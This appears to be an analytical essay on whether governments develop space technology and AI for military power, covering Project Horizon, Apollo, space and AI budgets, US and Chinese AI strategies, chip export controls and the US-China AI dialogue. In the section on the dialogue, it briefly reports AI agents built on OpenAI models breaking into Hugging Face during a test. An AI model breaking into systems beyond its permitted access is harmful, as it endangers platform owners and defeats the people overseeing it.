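In 1959 the US Army proposed a military base on the Moon. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, the plan, called Project Horizon, included a crew of up to twelve, a nuclear reactor and launch sites, with construction starting as early as 1964. The Army argued that an enemy could hardly destroy a force on the Moon, so the United States would always be able to retaliate. It warned that if the Soviets arrived first, they could keep Americans out, and it asked for the same priority as the Manhattan Project.

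The U.S.-China commission made the same request for AI in 2024. This is the reasoning of a defensive state that expects its rival to build. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun was already using it in 1952, when he told an audience in San Diego that there was little time to lose because the Soviets were thinking along the same lines. The Air Force presented American "space supremacy" as the way to keep the peace.

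Horizon was never built. Successive administrations also rejected or cancelled dozens of other schemes, among them a satellite interceptor, a military space plane and a crewed military station. Eisenhower's National Security Council judged that bombing from orbit would be costly and inefficient compared with missiles launched from land or submarines. *The Province of All Mankind* holds that political and ethical objections did as much to stop these schemes as cost and engineering problems did. The Army's report shows only that the Army wanted to arm the Moon, and a historian who relied on it alone would mistake that for United States policy.

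The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 turned part of this restraint into law. It bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon, claiming territory there, or building military bases on any celestial body. It does not ban spy satellites, conventional weapons in orbit, or missiles that only pass through space.

The treaty counts against the motive claim only to the extent that its parties gave up something they wanted. The Americans already thought orbital bombs worse than the missiles they had, so they gave up little. The Soviet Union kept testing a weapon that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circle, and the United States chose not to call this a breach. It is easy for states to renounce a weapon that neither side much wants. Still, the treaty meant that neither had to guard against the other changing its mind, though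 that reassurance may be weakening. In 2024 the American government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, and Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

### What Kennedy wanted from Apollo

On 21 November 1962 President Kennedy secretly recorded a meeting with NASA's leaders on whether Apollo needed about $400 million more that year. Brainerd Holmes, who ran crewed spaceflight, wanted the money, but NASA's administrator, James Webb, did not. Holmes was apparently the source of a *Time* article about the dispute, according to Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo*.

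In Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy asks whether the Moon landing is NASA's top priority, and Webb replies that it is one of several. Kennedy disagrees, saying that weather satellites, communications and most of the science could wait six or nine months because being second to the Moon by six months would be very serious. He says he is "not that interested in space". He also complains that nobody knows anything about a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford that supposedly makes America the world leader in its field.

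Kennedy's willingness to give up scientific value to beat a rival is good evidence of his motive. He also said that without the race he would have spread the spending over five or ten years. Rivalry was therefore a necessary motive for Apollo at that speed and cost, though not for having a space programme.

It is harder to tell what he hoped to gain by winning. His two reasons for the priority were the "defense implications" and the fact that the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system". A few minutes later he said the only justification for spending so much so fast was to show that America had started behind and overtaken the Russians. The first reason concerns arms and the others prestige, and he never weighed them against each other. He may also have exaggerated his indifference to science to win an argument about priorities.

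Webb, who defended the science, put more emphasis on its military value than Kennedy did. He said military power would depend on the advanced technology in NASA's other programmes. He also suspected that Kennedy might have done less well in the Cuban missile crisis, a month earlier, if Glenn's flight had not shown what American technology could do. If he was right, prestige had worked as a deterrent, so prestige and military power are hard to separate as motives.

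The contractors had their own reasons to want more work than NASA planned to give them. At a meeting, Webb told Kennedy that Boeing was ready to assign 7,000 men to the first stage of the Moon rocket, while NASA planned for 3,900. McDonnell wanted to spend $25 million a month on the Gemini capsule, but NASA allowed it $16 million. McDonnell had engineers coming free from a fighter-aircraft project and hoped to sell capsules to the Air Force. After the meeting, Webb put his case in a letter, and his phrase "preeminence in space" became NASA's watchword, according to NASA's Office of Logic Design.

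By September 1963, Congress was about to cut NASA's budget, and no spectacular American mission was due for a year. *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape*, by the historian John Logsdon (The Space Review, 2011), describes another recording, from 18 September. Kennedy told Webb that unless the Russians did something spectacular, the only way to defend Apollo was to put "a national security rather than a prestige label" on it. In a passage released by the JFK Library (2011), he said the programme would look like a stunt unless it had a military use. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, saw no direct military application. A review that ended just after Kennedy's death did not change Apollo's stated aims, though those present agreed that the programme had broad benefits for national security.

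In this case, Kennedy wanted to present a prestige project as defence, and his defence secretary refused to go along with it. Critics usually suspect governments of the opposite, presenting military projects as science. Officials who now tell legislators that AI is vital to national security may believe it, or they may have found, as Kennedy did, that this argument is the most likely to win funding.

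Two days after that meeting Kennedy proposed to the UN that Americans and Soviets might go to the Moon together, and in November he told Webb to prepare detailed proposals. A government that wanted the Moon as a military position would be unlikely to offer to share it. Kennedy had told the Soviet ambassador in August that if neither side used space for military purposes, only scientific prestige was at stake, and that even this was not very important. Logsdon thinks Kennedy was worried about re-election and wanted to protect Apollo from its critics, rather than find a way out of it.

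NASA's history gives mixed support to the idea that spending falls with the threat. Its share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966 and fell to about 1% by 1975. The decline began before the Moon landing, while the Vietnam War was absorbing money, so winning the race alone does not explain it. NASA also carried on after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In June 1993 the House of Representatives saved the planned space station by a single vote, and the Clinton administration brought Russia into the project, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers employed so that they would not sell missile technology abroad.

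### Rival histories of the space age

McDougall's larger argument is about the state at home. He defines technocracy as a system in which governments fund and manage technological change for their own purposes, and he thinks Sputnik pushed the United States into a version of it that Eisenhower had resisted. Power is central to this account, but much of it is the state's power over its own universities and industries, so the account is as relevant to the claim about consequences as to the claim about motive.

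The political scientist Daniel Deudney takes a more hostile view in *Dark Skies* (2020). He classes ballistic missiles as space weapons because they travel through space, which makes the main product of the space age a faster way to fight a nuclear war. He also expects that settling other worlds would make both war and tyranny more likely. His judgement of the space age so far depends heavily on counting missiles. Without them, its record includes weather forecasting, navigation and the policing of arms treaties, and governments would surely have built long-range missiles even if nobody had cared about space. In Deudney's favour, spaceflight enthusiasts such as Korolev and von Braun did much to develop the missile.

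Other historians begin with those enthusiasts. Asif Siddiqi's *The Red Rockets' Glare* (2010) traces the Soviet programme back to amateur societies and a popular craze for space travel that long predated the missile. Alexander MacDonald's *The Long Space Age* (2017) finds that private donors paid for most of the great American observatories of the nineteenth century, which makes heavy state funding look like the exception. Businesses also invested early, with AT&T paying for Telstar, a communications satellite launched four months before Kennedy's meeting with Webb.

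These histories conflict less than they seem to, because the engineers who wanted to explore space and the armed forces that wanted missiles could not have built the rockets without each other. The engineers needed enormous sums, and the armed forces had them. Historians will therefore find a dream of exploration if they study the engineers and a demand for missiles if they study the ministries.

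### Military and civil space budgets

During the Apollo years, the United States spent much more on civil space than on military space. In 1965, NASA had about $5 billion for space and the Defense Department about $1.6 billion. The current administration wants to spend more on military space than on NASA. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $59.7 billion for space capabilities, 143% more than the level enacted for 2026, according to the Department of War's *Overview* (2026). It requested about the same amount for AI and the associated command networks. It also requested $17.9 billion for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with some of its sensors and interceptors in orbit. The administration requested $18.8 billion for NASA, a 23% cut from the previous year's $24.4 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes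 $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026).

The two Pentagon figures may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. The *Overview* does not state whether Golden Dome's orbiting sensors also count as space capabilities, and it lists the same $14.4 billion for stopping drones under two headings. Most of the Golden Dome money depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists Golden Dome and space capabilities separately in the reconciliation request, at $17.1 billion and $11.7 billion. This suggests little overlap, but the $59.7 billion could still include money from both lines. The combined total is therefore between $59.7 billion and $77.6 billion.

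Budgets for whole agencies are easier to compare. The table's budget request for the Space Force, the military service that operates most of the Pentagon's satellites, includes $12 billion from the reconciliation bill.

| Billions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 Senate committee draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Force | 32 | 71.1 | 54.8 |
| NASA | 24.4 | 18.8 | 24.9 |
| All civil space | 42.6 | 35 | no total |

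The Space Force figures come from The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The last row comes from an Aerospace Corporation guide described in The Vanguard USA's *Aerospace Corp. tallies $42.6B in US civil space spending* (2026). The guide counts all space spending outside defence and intelligence in 19 departments and agencies. Whether the United States spent more on military or civil space in 2026 depends on which rows are compared. The Space Force received more than NASA but less than all the civil agencies together, and its budget excludes most spy satellite funding, which is secret. The comparison is clearer in the 2027 request, which would give the Space Force twice as much as all civil space.

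The budget request would raise NASA's spending on exploration, mainly the Moon and Mars programme, by 9% to $8.5 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request*. Science funding would fall from about $7.3 billion to $3.9 billion. Kennedy similarly put exploration ahead of science. Even the Senate subcommittee, which would restore the science funding, wants a mission to fetch rock samples from Mars as a proving ground for human exploration.

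Congress has enacted none of this. Committees in both chambers rejected the NASA cuts. House appropriators backed $55.5 billion for the Space Force and criticised how the administration planned to fund Golden Dome, as SatNews' *Congressional Oversight Reassertion* (2026) reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers Golden Dome $9.4 billion through the regular budget, a little over half of what the administration wanted. By 24 November the House had passed only three of the year's twelve spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A stopgap law was holding spending near 2026 levels until 11 December. In *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026), the Planetary Society expects the new Congress, which Democrats will control, to make the decision.

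Legislators and the president disagree less about military space than these disputes suggest. Either committee's figure would give the Space Force about 70% more than it received in 2026. The legislators differ from the president mainly in wanting to keep the science as well. The Senate committee also complained that the Space Force had awarded SpaceX two contracts, worth $4.16 billion and $2.29 billion, without meaningful competition. A government that buys military strength this way can unintentionally concentrate an industry.

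Worldwide, the split between civil and defence spending is more even. The consultancy Novaspace put government spending on space at about $135 billion in 2024, with about $73 billion of it for defence. But the United States accounted for more than half of the total, and outsiders have to estimate what China and Russia spend on military space.

### Whether the Moon is high ground

American strategists disagree about whether *cislunar space*, the region between the Earth and the Moon, has any military value. In 2020 the Space Force signed an agreement with NASA that extended its area of interest to the Moon's distance and beyond. Those who think the region does have military value point out that most military satellites lie within about 36,000 kilometres of the Earth, that the Moon is more than ten times as far away, and that few sensors cover the gap. A spacecraft could loop out towards the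 Moon and return to attack a satellite from a direction nobody was monitoring. The first state to reach the best landing sites on the Moon might also keep others away from them, as the Army feared in 1959.

Sceptics reply that wars happen on Earth and that the satellites used to fight them fly close to it. The scholar Bleddyn Bowen likens Earth orbit to a coastline beside the main theatre of war, which would put the Moon far out to sea. In 1948 an astronomer wrote in *Collier's* magazine that bombarding the Earth from the Moon would be like throwing rocks downhill. Weapons launched from there would take days to arrive, whereas a missile from a silo takes about half an hour. The delay would not matter for retaliation, which was the Army's purpose, but submarines can hide a retaliatory force much more cheaply. That seems the better explanation for why nobody built the base.

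The sceptics have the stronger case for now, but a government can spend heavily on a position of little value if it thinks its rival values that position. NASA currently plans to build a civilian Moon base. The Outer Space Treaty permits such a base and allows military personnel to work there for peaceful purposes, so a rival would find it hard to tell from a distance what the base was for.

### Military money for early AI

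Sputnik also led, indirectly, to much of the early funding for AI. The Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, in 1958 in response to the Soviet launch. From 1962 its computing office, under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, gave large and loosely supervised grants to universities such as MIT and Stanford. Licklider wanted computers that would help people think, and he expected them to improve military command. Few of the researchers were making anything a soldier could use. For example, DARPA funded Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that planned routes and moved slowly around rooms full of blocks.

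The military provided most of the money for early AI research, but for a decade its motives made little difference to the laboratories' daily work, which was mainly scientific. Those motives came to matter much more after Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, part of a defence bill for fiscal 1970, which barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct relation to a military function. DARPA began asking for practical results, and some AI projects lost their funding.

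The Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA launched in 1983, was openly military. The agency spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA planned to advance chips, parallel computers and AI software together, and to prove them in three applications: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

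The motives behind DARPA's programme were nonetheless mixed. Much of the urgency came from Japan, an ally, which had announced a national project to build intelligent "fifth generation" computers. DARPA's managers also disagreed about the purpose of the applications. Robert Kahn, who led the computing office, mainly wanted to build up the underlying technology, while DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on visible military products because Congress would pay for them. Kennedy had wanted a military label for Apollo for the same reason.

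The results fell well short of the plan. In 1985 the vehicle drove itself along about a kilometre of road at roughly walking pace. Two years later it reached about 20 kilometres an hour, but it still had trouble with shadows and changing light, and DARPA soon abandoned it. The Pacific Fleet got some use from a planning system, and the funding did a lot to advance parallel computing. Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative did not produce the machine intelligence it had promised. Critics at the time feared that the initiative would hand dangerous decisions to computers, but the computers were not good enough to make those decisions.

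In this case a state built AI for military power, and the AI failed to deliver it. That offers little reassurance about today's AI, because the software of the 1980s could do so little. The case is more useful as a warning that plans and budgets show the power a government hopes to gain, which may be more than it gets. Funding has also changed since the 1960s, when DARPA could shape the whole field because almost no one else was paying for it. Private companies now bear most of the cost of frontier AI.

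### The East India Company

Gautam Mukunda, writing for Bloomberg in 2026, offers the East India Company as a precedent for what AI companies could become. London merchants founded the Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1765 it won the right to tax Bengal, and it raised those taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people and possibly ten million. Two centuries after its founding, it ruled much of India with an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. The Company also minted coins and ran courts, and its soldiers swore loyalty to it rather than to the Crown.

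The East India Company is a good example of the consequence claim coming true without the motive claim, at least at the start. The merchants who founded it in 1600 had not planned to conquer territory. Its directors in London mostly wanted dividends and often complained about the cost of their officers' wars. The Company had armed itself to protect its trading posts from French rivals and local rulers. After 1765 its conquests brought in tax revenue, which paid for more soldiers, who conquered more land.

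Parliament did eventually bring the Company under control, but the process took 85 years. Parliament began to regulate the Company in 1773, when it needed a rescue loan, put its political affairs under a government board in 1784, and ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813. The Crown took over its territory and army in 1858, after the Indian uprising of 1857. This moved power from a company to a state but gave Indians no more say over their government.

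Mukunda accepts that no AI company has a quarter of a million soldiers, but adds that drones may make soldiers unnecessary. He also grants that no company has yet monopolised AI, and that the AI executives who sat with G7 leaders in 2026 were there by invitation. Several large firms can share a very profitable market, as they do in cloud computing, so he goes too far in claiming that the AI companies' valuations make sense only if one of them becomes a monopolist.

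He doesn't discuss other differences between the East India Company and AI companies. The Company had a royal charter that allowed it to make war. It operated months by sea from London, in what remained of the Mughal Empire, where no state was strong enough to stop it. AI companies keep most of their data centres in countries whose governments could cut off the electricity. Their customers can also go elsewhere, which Bengal's taxpayers could not. The comparison would become closer if a government came to rely on one company's systems so heavily that it could not switch them off without serious harm to itself.

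In the 1770s, according to Mukunda, almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held shares in the East India Company or took payments from it, even though they had to decide whether to restrain it. This conflict of interest may be the part of the Company's history that applies most easily to AI.

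## Government AI strategies and export controls

Governments' private records on AI are still closed, so the evidence of what they want from it comes mainly from their published strategies. In these, they explain why they want AI and sometimes name the rival they hope to beat. Officials write these documents to persuade, so it also helps to look at policies that require governments to give something up, such as the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

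### American plans

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security begin by declaring that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They expect the winner to set the world's standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits", and they note that America won the space race. On the same page, they promise that AI will bring new drugs and materials, better education and the ability to read ancient scrolls.

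The recommendations are more civilian than the opening. Only two of the plan's 30 sections mention the armed forces in their titles, one on AI in the Defense Department and one on secure data centres for military and intelligence agencies. Most of the rest deal with permits, electricity, research, training and the use of AI by ordinary firms and agencies. But a broader count that includes cybersecurity, incident response, the protection of AI companies from spies, export controls, tests for national security risks and biosecurity would come to 11 sections.

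A section can also contain military content that its title doesn't indicate. The plan recommends agreements that would give the Defense Department priority use of commercial computing in a national emergency. Under such an agreement, a data centre that a company built for paying customers would also be reserve computing capacity for the military, even if the company never intended that.

Other parts of the plan pursue both growth and power. The White House argues that slow adoption by large organisations limits AI's benefits more than any lack of models does, which is close to Ding's view of how countries gain economic strength. It also wants to sell American chips, models and software to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", partly to keep those countries from depending on America's rivals. The exports would bring in money as well as influence. The chip designer Arm welcomes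 their promotion in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of endorsements published by the White House.

The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, is much blunter. In an AI strategy dated 9 January, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to pursue "Military AI Dominance". He set up seven projects: three on fighting, two on intelligence and two on giving staff AI tools. One would use AI agents from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. Hegseth also wants the military to use new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and wants contracts to allow "any lawful use" of them.

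He told his commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, his position amounts to choosing a lower safety level to go faster.

The strategy clearly shows that the American armed forces want AI for power, but a defence ministry has few other reasons to want it. Hegseth also plans to take advantage of hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment. That is evidence that the military wants to use the AI boom, but much weaker evidence that the military caused it.

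### Chinese plans

China's State Council published its main AI plan in July 2017. The council calls AI a new focus of international competition before it turns to economic growth and public services (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It says the major developed countries already treat AI as a way to become more competitive and protect national security, and it wants China to seize the initiative. American officials now cite foreign competitors in much the same way, as the theory of the security dilemma would predict.

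The plan's numerical targets are economic. By 2030 the council wanted China to have a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion, and to be "the world's primary AI innovation center". Long passages cover factories, farms, hospitals and elderly care. Defence is a separate task, under the heading of military-civilian integration. Civilian researchers are to take part in defence projects, AI is to support military command, war simulations and equipment, and defence technology is to be put to civilian use.

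The council also expects AI to detect changes in "group cognition" and psychology early enough for the authorities to respond, and to help maintain social stability. This is power over China's own citizens, so it bears strongly on the claim that AI will concentrate power but isn't evidence that states build AI to project power abroad.

The National People's Congress adopted China's latest five-year plan, the 15th, in March 2026. Accounts of the plan differ in emphasis. Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, stresses a shift to "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and unmanned weapons. UNEP's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development*, an abstract in the United Nations' legal database, stresses the quality of economic growth and a modern industrial system. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) combines the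 two, reporting that Beijing wants AI throughout its industry and treats technological dominance as a core goal of national security. All three accounts can be accurate, because a national plan covers both military and economic policy.

China's tone may have changed more than its aims. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reported that Wang Zhigang, a vice minister of science, already presented that year's AI plan as a step towards global leadership in science and technology. In the new plan, China promises "extraordinary measures" to reach that goal. The researcher Meicen Sun, quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), says that five years earlier Chinese policymakers mainly worried about falling too far behind the United States.

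### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 aims to make the EU a global leader in AI through computing centres, data, skills, business adoption and simpler rules. Two months earlier, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had told a summit in Paris that the AI race was far from over. The plan contains little on defence, partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Commission's defence white paper of March 2025 does cover military AI, and groups it with quantum technology, cyber and electronic warfare as one of seven military priorities.

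Britain, a middle power, also sets out its civilian and military aims for AI in separate documents. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, covers growth, public services and computing capacity, and recommends that Britain make AI as well as buy it. The Ministry of Defence published its own AI strategy in 2022, with the ambition of being the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation in AI "for our size".

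China put its plans for civilian and military AI in one document. This is part of the reason that comparing only the main national plans might suggest China cares far more about military AI than Britain or the EU does.

### Counting aims across many strategies

In *The State's Role in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Papyshev and Yarime (2023) analysed 31 national AI strategies. They coded the texts by hand for 13 functions of the state, including research, regulation, skills and national security, and used software to find words that tend to occur together. They grouped the functions into three roles: developing AI, controlling it and promoting it. East Asian and post-Soviet states leaned towards development, EU members towards control, and the United States, Britain and Ireland towards promotion.

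National security is therefore a recurring subject, but it does not define any of the three roles. This is weak evidence against the idea that most governments present AI chiefly as a weapon. The coding does not show what share of governments put security first, because it records what states propose to do, but not how they rank their reasons. Funding for research would receive the same code whether the government wanted to build missiles or cure cancer.

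It is harder to rank the governments' reasons for pursuing AI. The American executive order that Hegseth quotes seeks AI dominance to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Security comes last, but the order of the list may not reflect priority, and the list matters little if dominance is itself the goal. China's State Council put international competition and security ahead of growth, but spent far more pages on growth.

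Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink calls the strategy essential to air and space "dominance". The document cites Hegseth's strategy as an authority, and Hegseth's strategy cites the president's order. A researcher who counted all three as separate evidence would largely be counting one decision about wording three times. The wording can change for a different audience, too. The government's public web page, *AI Action Plan*, replaces the original's "military benefits" with "security benefits".

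### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of describing AI as a race, even if nobody is running one, from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Talk of a race can make rivals suspicious and discourage cooperation. A real race gives developers a reason to neglect safety, and a victory could concentrate power in whichever group held the technology. They argued about these risks but did not measure how often people describe AI as a race or what effects this has.

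In *Mainframes* (2020), Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period to see how often they described AI as a competition. The number of articles that did so rose steeply, but their share of all articles about AI fell because other coverage grew faster. A critic who collected only the competition articles would have missed that decline. But the study ended well before the current AI boom, and newspapers are a poor guide to what ministers think.

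Other researchers have compared talk of an AI race with what states do. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race because spending on it was too low and was not rising fast enough. He still worried that armed forces would rush unsafe systems into use. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China was racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2026.

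Even if talk of a race doesn't reliably describe what governments do, it may influence them, because governments that wrongly believe they are in a race can start one.

### Why officials may not mean what they write

Officials write AI strategies to win things such as funding and public acceptance. A ministry that wants funding has a reason to stress foreign threats, as Kennedy had when he sought money for Apollo. A government that wants the public to accept data centres, higher demand for electricity and changes at work has a reason to stress public welfare. The White House promises high-paying construction jobs and assures Americans that AI will complement their work without replacing it. Officials there may believe this, but they would have written it even if they didn't.

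These biases push in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. A strategy also has to satisfy many agencies that each want their own subject included, so the number of pages on a subject may reflect bargaining between them. Hegseth's strategy refers to special initiatives in a classified annex, which the public cannot read and which may well be more military than the published parts.

Admissions deserve more trust when they embarrass the people who make them. China's State Council conceded in 2017 that the country lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips, and it had little reason to invent this weakness. Hegseth's acceptance of imperfect alignment is similarly awkward, though he may have expected his readers to admire it.

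### Chip controls as a costly act

Export controls are a better test of a government's aims for AI than its statements are. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. The Commerce Department gave mainly military reasons. It said China was using such technology to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions. It also mentioned human rights abuses.

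The Trump administration kept this reasoning in its July 2025 plan. The White House argues that advanced computing makes economic growth and "novel military capabilities" possible, and that the United States should therefore deny it to adversaries. It proposes checking the location of chips to catch smuggling, controlling exports of more of the parts that go into chipmaking machines, and threatening tariffs if allies sell China what American firms cannot.

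The controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars. In April 2025 the administration also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. The government's loss was in tax revenue. If half of the $8 billion had been taxable profit, the Treasury would have lost about $840 million at the 21% corporate rate. That estimate is a better guide to what the government gave up than Nvidia's losses are, though the government also risked Chinese retaliation.

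The export controls are good evidence that American officials wanted to keep China from gaining military strength. They are much weaker evidence about why America builds AI, because a country that wanted AI only for its hospitals might still refuse to sell chips to a state it feared.

Beijing rejects the military explanation and accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back China's economy. But ordinary protectionism increases sales for a country's own firms, and under these export controls one of America's most valuable companies lost much of a large market. The controls make more commercial sense for American AI developers than for chipmakers, because developers gain if their Chinese competitors are short of chips.

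The administration soon loosened the controls. In July 2025, about a week before the White House published its plan for stricter enforcement, Nvidia announced that the government would let it sell the H20 again. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to talks about Chinese rare-earth magnets and said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to selected buyers in China in return for 25%. By the measure used in the export rules, the H200 has more than six times the computing performance of the H20. Trump continued to withhold the newer Blackwell chips.

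Critics in Congress accused Trump of putting revenue ahead of security. Suppose an H200 sells for $30,000 and the government receives $7,500 of that. If that payment were the only benefit, allowing the sale would mean that officials valued the military harm from one more chip in China at less than $7,500. But they also hoped to gain from trade concessions and from Chinese dependence on American technology, which would itself be a form of economic power.

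The loosening therefore rules out a simple version of the motive claim, in which denying China military strength outweighs everything else, but it doesn't show that money outweighs everything else. The comparison with 2022 is imperfect because a different president was in office then, though one administration both blocked the H20 and released it within three months.

The 15th Five-Year Plan is China's first since the export controls took effect, but the controls did not create China's ambitions. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that Chinese officials have hoped to advance in high technology for decades. The controls may still have made Chinese leaders more anxious to produce their own chips.

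### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping ended a three-day summit in Washington with an agreement to keep talking about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was to take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical. Both provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The U.S. statement uses "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, while the Chinese one uses "AI".

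The agreement was part of a larger bargain. The same summit produced a $30 billion arrangement to reduce tariffs and a new trade council, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, so AI may not have been either leader's main goal.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to have a narrow purpose. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one country might warn the other if an AI agent broke into computers there. This is realistic, since hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a test. Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the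 most that current relations allow. He believes the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to think it can catch up.

By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep them under human control. He also spoke of combining competition with responsible leadership, but none of the subjects he listed would require either country to build less AI.

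The dialogue is some evidence against the bleakest view of the rivalry, in which each government welcomes any harm to the other. But even a greedy state would want to know that an attack on its power grid was an accident. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on building missiles for decades. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it helps to end a race if each side can see whether the other has stopped building, and a channel for reporting accidents would not show that. An agreement to inspect data centres would come closer to showing it, but a greedy state would have much more reason to refuse.

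### The White House accord

Four days after the summit ended, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, but the accord has no legal force.

The accord is weak evidence of government restraint because it requires so little of the government. It neither leaves companies alone nor takes control of them, though a government that wanted as much power as possible from AI might have been expected to do one or the other. But armed forces need systems that work as intended, so even a state that cared only about military strength would want its suppliers to have good internal controls. Calls for stronger checks also continued after the accord. The complaint in The Business Times about companies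 judging their own products came more than a month later.

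## Where government AI money goes

Most of the White House's 2025 AI plan concerns civilian matters, but most of the AI that the federal government buys under contract is for the armed forces. A series of studies for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has tracked these purchases since 2022. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) attributes 98.9% of the potential value of federal AI contracts to the Defense Department. This is probably the best budget figure that supporters can cite for the claim that governments build AI to project power. However, the government has committed only a small part of that money, and contracts are only one way it pays for AI.

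### What the Brookings researchers counted

The researchers searched a commercial database for federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. They recorded the *obligated value*, which is the money the government has committed, and the *potential value*, which is the most it could spend if it used every option.

| | 2022 report | 2024 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
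| Contracts | 472 | 489 | 1,743 |
| Obligated value | $261 million | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | $355 million | $4.56 billion | $91.8 billion |
| Defence share of potential value | 76% | 95% | 98.9% |
| Obligated as a share of potential value | 74% | 15% | 8% |

The first column uses the 2022 sums from the later reports. The original report, Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, counted 663 contracts. It found more than $1 billion in the main category (professional, scientific and technical services) and put defence's share of that at 87%. If the original figures are more accurate, the military share has risen much less since 2022 than the table suggests.

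The early data may also include contracts unrelated to AI. The only companies with more than five contracts each in the original report were AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences, so the search may have matched the "AI" in their names. AI Solutions had 56 contracts with NASA, for which it does a lot of ordinary spaceflight engineering. Removing these false matches would raise the military share in 2022 and make the later rise even smaller.

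Some of the growth rates in the 2026 report don't match its dollar amounts. Denford and colleagues put the growth in defence's potential value at 1,568% between the first two reports and 1,605% between the last two, but the dollar amounts give about 1,507% and 2,000%. For the Department of Health and Human Services, they report a 448% rise from $27 million to $138 million, which is actually a 411% rise. The overall rates, 966% for obligated value and 1,912% for potential value, are correct.

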